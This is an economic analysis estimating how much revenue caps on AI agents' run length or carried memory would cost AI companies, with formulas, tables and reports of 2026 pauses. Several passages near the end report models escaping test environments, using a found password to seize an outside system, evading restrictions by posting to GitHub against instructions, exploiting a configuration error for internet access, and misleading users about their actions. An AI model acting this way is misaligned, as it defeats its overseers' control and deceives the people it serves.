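This evidence could mean that a cap would be expensive, because it would use up employee attention that companies are already short of. At Anthropic's ratio, an hour of an employee's time directs six agent-hours, or about $24 of tokens at the price used above. If hand-offs take that hour away from other agents, the AI company loses $24 in sales. It would then lose $48 from the two extra hours of employee time in the 40-hour job, almost a third of the job's revenue. Under a one-hour cap, the loss would be about $470, nearly three times the job's revenue. These figures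 are probably too high, because other agents can keep working while a person checks one of them.

A cap might instead add little human work, if people already interrupt most long tasks. OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. Those hours are OpenAI's estimate of how long a person would need. At four times human speed, the agents would have worked for one to two hours, so an eight-hour cap wouldn't have affected these tasks even without the interventions. A one-hour cap would have required one hand-off in most of them.

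An intervention isn't always equivalent to a hand-off, though. It may be a ten-second, one-line correction, or it may come five minutes into the work and leave a long stretch still to divide. Nearly half of the successful tasks needed no intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the unclear cases.

For an eight-hour cap, the second reading seems much closer to the truth. The 80% waiting time occurs in interactive sessions, where almost every run is far too short for the cap to matter. The extra hand-offs would occur in unattended work, where an overnight job would need one or two. Heavy users could easily afford that. The median researcher at OpenAI uses more than $600 of tokens a day, and one half-hour hand-off at $100 an hour would add $50, or about 8%, to that amount.

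The human work that a one-hour cap would add is harder to estimate, because it depends on how seriously people take the checks. If agents are allowed to do most of them, the added work is modest. If a person has to do each one, many customers will probably find a way around them, as the company with the 2x mandate did, or approve the work without reading it. That would protect AI companies' revenue but defeat the purpose of having a person there. If a regulator insisted on proper reviews, the added work would be closer to the 19.5 hours.

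Both estimates will rise if agents need less help. People who now correct an agent every hour lose nothing to a one-hour cap, but they would lose something if the agent could work longer without correction.

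## Calculating what a cap would forfeit

To estimate the revenue that a cap would cost, we can multiply three fractions for each product and add up the results.

### The formula

share of revenue lost = Σ (s × a × u)

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| s | The product's share of all revenue | Accounts, prospectuses and forecasts |
| a | The part of the product's revenue that comes from runs above the cap or depends on forbidden state | Data on run length, weighted by spending |
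| u | The part of that revenue that shorter or segmented work can't recover | Prices, hand-off costs and tests of segmented work |

Suppose agents bring in 22% of a company's revenue, 40% of that comes from runs above the cap, and the company could recover only half of that 40%. The loss is 0.22 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 4.4% of revenue. The 22% comes from OpenAI's early-2025 plan for 2029, but the other two figures are round numbers assumed for illustration. On the $125 billion of revenue in that plan, the loss would be $5.5 billion a year.

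If revenue grows at an annual rate g, losing a share L of it sets a company back by −ln(1 − L) / ln(1 + g) years. OpenAI's latest forecast requires revenue to grow by about 77% a year, so losing 4.4% of revenue would set the company back by about four weeks.

The value of u depends on how many customers stay and how much they pay. If customers with a fraction q of the affected spending accept shorter runs, and their bills fall to a fraction r of what they were, then u = 1 − q × r. The hundred-step bug fix in the billing section cost $3.98 as one run and between $2.38 and $3.90 as five, so r was between 60% and 98%. If r is 80% and customers with a tenth of the affected spending leave, the company fails to recover 28% of the affected spending.

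Averaging the inputs before multiplying them can give a badly wrong answer. Take two products with equal revenue. One earns 40% of its revenue above the cap and loses 10% of that, while the other earns 2% above the cap and loses 80% of that. The cap forfeits 2.8% of their combined revenue, but multiplying the average inputs, 21% and 45%, gives 9.5%.

### What a cap would cost today

Anthropic is the easier company to estimate, because it earns most of its revenue from usage and has published some data on how customers use its agents. It doesn't report revenue by type of work, so the estimate below assumes that 50% comes from coding, 20% from other agent work, and 30% from chat and simple model calls. Nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's API study were in software engineering, which makes the coding share plausible but doesn't confirm it.

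Each cell in the next table gives a low, middle and high value.

| Cap | Coding revenue above the cap | Other agent revenue above the cap | Part not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3%, 10%, 36% | 2%, 8%, 25% | 10%, 30%, 60% |
| 8 hours | 0.1%, 2%, 10% | 0.5%, 3%, 16% | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| 1 week | 0%, 0.1%, 1% | 0%, 0.2%, 2% | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| State cap | 2%, 10%, 30% | 2%, 10%, 30% | 5%, 15%, 40% |

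The one-hour figures for coding come from the earlier division of coding revenue. The high eight-hour figure assumes that half of coding spending goes to unattended agents, and that a fifth of that half goes to runs longer than eight hours. The 16% is the generous upper estimate for the four sellers of operations agents. The one-week figures are guesses, because there is hardly any evidence of paid runs that long.

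The values in the last column are also largely judgment. The low ones are for work like the Bun port, where good tests let short runs replace a long one, and the high ones are for tangled work with few checks. Values are higher for a one-hour cap because it requires many more hand-offs. The values for all three time caps are based on the assumption that the next run receives only readable notes and finished work. If the software could reload the saved context, the company would recover more, and the main loss would come from customers who didn't want to pay for the hand-offs.

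The state cap needs an exemption before anyone can sensibly estimate its effect on revenue. A run ends when the model answers and waits for a person, so the transcript sent back with the person's next message counts as carried state. A literal ban on saved contexts would make ordinary conversation impossible and affect nearly all revenue from chat and interactive coding. The estimate therefore assumes that a transcript may carry over within a session but not to the next day. It also assumes that 0%, 5% or 20% of chat revenue depends on memory that people can't read.

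For the one-hour cap, the middle values give

(0.50 × 0.10 × 0.30) + (0.20 × 0.08 × 0.30) = 2.0%

The same calculation gives 0.3% for the eight-hour cap, 0.02% for the one-week cap and 1.3% for the state cap. On a run rate of $80 billion, the previous cap would forfeit $1.6 billion a year, the eight-hour cap about $260 million, the one-week cap $14 million and the state cap $1 billion.

Anthropic already accepts risks of this size for other reasons. According to Sacra, it estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. All four middle estimates are smaller than what Anthropic could lose by enforcing those rules.

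### Projected revenue and whole workers

Companies expect to sell agents that are more persistent than today's. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, described the company's next phase as agents that run continuously, carry context over time and act across tools, according to Investor.bg's *Приходите на OpenAI са надхвърлили 20 млрд. долара през 2025 г*. A company could build much of this from short runs linked by good notes, but a forecast for 2030 should still allow for more revenue above each cap than there is today.

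Agents make up 22%, 42% and 59% of OpenAI's 2030 revenue in the low, middle and high cases. The low figure is the share in the old plan. The middle and high figures are the ceilings from the early-2026 forecast, without and with consumer subscriptions. If agents replace whole workers, their share is 80% in all three cases.

| Cap | Agent revenue above the cap, 2030 forecast | Agent revenue above the cap, whole workers |
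|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10%, 25%, 60% | 20%, 50%, 80% |
| 8 hours | 1%, 10%, 35% | 5%, 25%, 60% |
| 1 week | 0%, 1%, 10% | 0.5%, 5%, 30% |
| State cap | 5%, 20%, 50% | 20%, 50%, 90% |

The unrecovered parts stay the same as today, except for the state cap. Its unrecovered part is set at 10%, 40% and 80%, because notes may be a poor substitute for learning on the job if agents replace whole workers. Nobody has measured any of these future values. The range is meant to be wide enough to include the views of both Dwarkesh Patel and Dario Amodei.

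| Cap | Today | 2030 forecast | Whole workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.0% (0.2–14%) | 3.2% (0.2–21%) | 12% (1.6–38%) |
| 8 hours | 0.3% (0.01–4%) | 0.8% (0.01–10%) | 4% (0.2–24%) |
| 1 week | 0.02% (0–0.5%) | 0.1% (0–3%) | 0.8% (0.02–12%) |
| State cap | 1.3% (0.1–11%) | 1.3% (0.1–12%) | 16% (1.6–58%) |

The ranges in brackets come from setting every input low or every input high at once. They aren't confidence intervals, and the ends are less likely than the middle because several independent guesses would all have to be wrong in the same direction.

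OpenAI forecasts $350 billion in revenue for 2030. On that forecast, an eight-hour cap would cost it $2.9 billion in the middle case and $36 billion in the high case. The middle-case loss equals about five days of OpenAI's growth. If AI companies instead earned $500 billion a year from replacing workers, the eight-hour cap would cost them $20 billion and the state cap $80 billion.

A regulator who wanted to rule out unified long-horizon agents would need both kinds of cap. Some revenue appears in both rows, so their sum is an upper bound on the revenue the two caps would forfeit together. In the middle cases, an eight-hour cap with a state cap would forfeit at most 2.1% of the 2030 forecast, or at most 20% if agents replace whole workers.

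### Which input moves the answer most

The estimated loss from an eight-hour cap depends almost entirely on how much revenue comes from runs longer than eight hours. The table starts from the middle case for 2030, a loss of 0.84%, and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Loss at the low value | Loss at the high value | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of revenue, 22% to 59% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.7 |
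| Part above the cap, 1% to 35% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 35 |
| Part not recovered, 5% to 50% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 10 |

This ranking reflects how uncertain each input is. Investors pay the most attention to the agent share, but it matters least here because published forecasts already agree on it to within a factor of three. Spending by run length matters most because no company publishes it. Anthropic could calculate it for at least some customers, since it charges for hosted agents by the hour while a session is active.

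The ranking changes for a state cap in a world of AI workers, where the middle estimate of the loss is 16%. Varying the share that depends on forbidden state moves the loss between 6% and 29%, while varying the share not recovered moves it between 4% and 32%. The loss therefore depends slightly more on how well a page of notes can replace experience than on how many agents have experience to lose.

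This calculation covers one year's revenue and assumes that nothing else changes. A cap might push companies to improve their notes, hand-offs and tests, which would reduce the unrecovered part over time. It could equally discourage them from developing products that need long runs, and the formula can't include revenue from products nobody has thought of yet.

### Revenue, profit and customers' gains

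Under a cap, profit would fall by less than revenue because the agents would use fewer chips. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, according to Sacra. If that spending fell in proportion to revenue, Anthropic would save 58 cents for each dollar of revenue it lost. But the spending includes training, and most of Anthropic's future computing bills are fixed by contract, so Anthropic would save money only if it could sell the spare capacity or avoid renting more. In the third quarter it had to use $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute, so it probably could have used some spare capacity.

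A cap could cost customers far more than it costs AI companies. The 40-hour agent job in the section on hand-offs uses about $160 in tokens and replaces $16,000 of an engineer's work. If the customer abandons the job because of an eight-hour cap, the AI company loses $160 in revenue and the customer loses a saving of almost $16,000. If the customer continues the job under the cap, the AI company loses little or nothing, and the customer pays $200 for four hand-offs.

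So the revenue figure would be a poor measure of a cap's cost to the economy. A loss of 0.3% of Anthropic's run rate is about $260 million. If all of that came from customers giving up jobs as valuable as this one, they would lose about a hundred times as much, or $26 billion. That is an extreme case, because customers are most likely to abandon jobs that were barely worth doing, and some of the lost revenue would come from lower bills on jobs that still get done.

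Gains from a faster process are also fairly robust to a short delay. Sacra mentions a report that the accounting firm PwC shortened an insurance underwriting process from 10 weeks to 10 days. It is unclear whether any agent in that process ran for more than a few minutes. Even if the cap added a full day of waiting for hand-offs, the customer would keep most of the improvement.

### Agents that build the next model

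AI companies also run many agents that no customer pays for. Citing Anthropic's amended prospectus, Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, exceeded its monthly personnel costs, excluding share awards, for the first time in April 2026. The value of that use rose more than 250-fold between January and September, nearly doubling every month.

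The agents run experiments, prepare training data, automate evaluations, and write and review code. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The study of GitHub programmers showed that lines of code are a weak measure of progress. List prices also exceed what the computing costs Anthropic. But the company clearly considers this work central to its plans.

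The formula counts these runs as zero because they bring in no revenue directly. If a cap applied to them and delayed every new model by m months, and revenue arrived equally late, the loss in a given year would be

1 − (1 + g)^(−m/12)

At 77% annual growth, a one-month delay would cost 4.6% of that year's revenue, and a three-month delay 13%. The one-month loss is over five times the middle estimate of what an eight-hour cap would cost in 2030. These figures probably overstate the effect, because revenue also grows when new customers adopt existing models. Still, whether a cap covers research inside the companies could matter more than any difference between products.

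It's hard to say whether an eight-hour cap would delay research by a month or by a day. The evidence in the section on hand-offs suggests a short delay, because people still step in often. But the plan to automate AI research depends on agents needing less help.

Longer internal runs do exist. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four models in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. One model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to take control of an outside system. An eight-hour cap would have interrupted all of these sessions, but it might not have prevented the break-ins, which could have happened in the first hour.

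### A cap on one company

The estimates so far are for a limit that applies to every seller. If it applies to only one company, customers who want long runs can buy them elsewhere, and they may move the rest of their business there too.

In the middle case for an eight-hour cap today, runs above the limit bring in 1.6% of Anthropic's revenue, and the company loses about a fifth of that, or 0.3% of its revenue. The loss would be larger if some customers moved all their work to a competitor. For example, if the customers who start those runs provide 40% of revenue in total, mostly from shorter work, and customers with a tenth of that spending leave, Anthropic loses 4% of its revenue. The 40% and the tenth are illustrative, but Anthropic's revenue is concentrated enough for such a loss. Losing one of its five largest customers would cost it about 5% of revenue on average.

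Customers can switch providers quickly because most of Anthropic's revenue isn't under long-term contract. According to Sacra, companies often buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work to whichever has the better model for a task. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, reportedly moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product.

Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal chart of spending on the two companies' models. OpenAI's share of that spending rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after it launched GPT-6 in September, then fell to the mid-30s. Freedom Bunker is a weak source, and the data comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers buy many companies' models in one place. Its users can probably switch models more easily than a bank that has spent a year on security approvals.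 But with swings this large, it is hard to believe that a company could limit its own agents for long without losing revenue.

The companies seem to agree. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to stop training powerful models if it couldn't control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow development unless the whole industry does. A government cap on every seller would remove this problem, at least among companies that governments could reach.

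A cap would be harder to enforce on open-weight models, because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models trail the best closed models by about four months. If task horizons double every seven months, a model four months behind has a horizon about two-thirds as long. The 64-hour task from the section on short runs, split into eight segments with perfect checks, would take the best closed model about 91 agent-hours and the open-weight model about 107. The gap would be wider if horizons doubled faster.

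With a gap that small, a customer could easily prefer an uncapped open model if it were cheaper, particularly for work that doesn't divide well. But the cap would give customers little reason to switch for work that can be divided easily. Attempting the 64-hour task in one run, the older model would succeed less than 2% of the time and waste far more computing than the best model would under the cap.

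Some customers already build agents on open models. Cursor's coding model, Composer 2.5, is based on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and American firms such as Fireworks offer the newer Kimi K3 on servers in the United States. A regulator could apply a cap to those firms as it would to Anthropic. It would be much harder to enforce a cap on a company that ran the model in its own data centre, though a large, audited business might comply anyway.

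### What happened to revenue during the 2026 pauses

AI companies stopped or delayed several systems in 2026, mostly for safety reasons. None of the companies imposed a horizon cap, but if restricting powerful agents quickly destroyed revenue, we should have seen some sign of it.

| Event | What stopped | What customers could still buy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental long-horizon model | Internal use | All existing products |
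| OpenAI's August pause | Parts of training, for two weeks | All existing products |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and internal use of frontier models, for 11 days | Apparently all existing products |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The planned October release | Earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5 | All access, for 19 days | Other Claude models |

The experimental model is the closest to the agents that a cap would limit. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that OpenAI designed it to work alone for long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction in their test environment, but this one often kept trying to get around it. In one case, it posted to public GitHub repositories despite an instruction to use only Slack. OpenAI stopped using it internally, fixed the weaknesses and then resumed limited use. The model wasn't on sale, so its withdrawal couldn't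 reduce revenue directly.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that work on customer products also continued during the August pause. The more lasting effect was on costs, as OpenAI said its new safeguards would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. An internal cap might likewise make research more expensive without taking anything away from customers.

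OpenAI paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause affected models that used tools inside the company. During the pause, agents directed to attack their own restrictions found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that OpenAI barred internet access during frontier training from then on.

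OpenAI's revenue rose by around 50% to $10 billion in the quarter that included the August and September pauses. Its adjusted operating margin also improved, from −150% to −109%, according to PYMNTS. This doesn't show that pauses are harmless, because GPT-6 went on sale in September and sold well, which could have hidden a small loss elsewhere. Any damage from two weeks without training would also appear only months later, when the next model came out late or was worse than it would have been.

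GPT-6.1 Astra looks more promising as a test, because customers would have been able to buy it. It could complete difficult tasks from start to finish without help, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns*. In tests, it misled users about its actions more than OpenAI would accept and went beyond what they had asked it to do. OpenAI announced in late September that it wouldn't release the model.

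OpenAI's annualised revenue then stalled in October and November, leaving it about $12 billion below the company's internal outlook. Nobody outside the company knows whether that outlook assumed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved. If OpenAI had expected Astra to bring in the full $12 billion, shelving it would have cost a fifth of planned revenue, more than the high estimate for any cap today. The sources quoted by Hindustan Times mostly blame the shortfall on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI did release. Judging by the OpenRouter chart, customers also seem to have been moving to Anthropic at about the same time.

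Even a proven loss from shelving the model would be weak evidence of the value of long runs, because customers would have lost its skill on short tasks too. Under a horizon cap, they could have bought the same model and used it in shorter runs.

The choice of revenue measure also causes confusion. Reports in September put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion, but the figure for the end of that month later proved to be about $50 billion. The higher figure included gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as Nvidia, according to a person quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Comparing September's $70 billion with November's $50 billion would therefore show a collapse just after the pause, caused entirely by a change in counting.

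The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 was unrelated to how long agents run, but it is a better natural experiment because demand didn't affect its timing and customers had an obvious substitute from the same seller. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled the model for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell them apart from other users, according to AI Central's *Grounded*. Other Claude models kept working, and Anthropic directed customers to Opus 4.8.

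The withdrawal came too early in the model's life to give a good measure of lost sales. Fable 5 was free for subscribers until 22 June, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, so for the first ten days of the outage Anthropic could have lost direct sales only from customers who paid by usage. The model came back after 19 days with stricter filters. Subscribers could use it for at most half of their weekly allowance until 7 July and had to pay by usage after that, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. A company studying the effect of the outage would also have to separate it from the effects of the filters and the new price.

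Anthropic's run rate rose from over $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, so the outage didn't stop its growth. Quarterly growth slowed sharply afterwards, which Mowshowitz attributes to weaker models relative to competitors, concerns about how Anthropic retains Fable users' data, and possibly the season. Anthropic also cut prices. Nobody has published how much Fable 5 spending moved to Opus 4.8 during those 19 days, the one number from this episode that would help estimate u.
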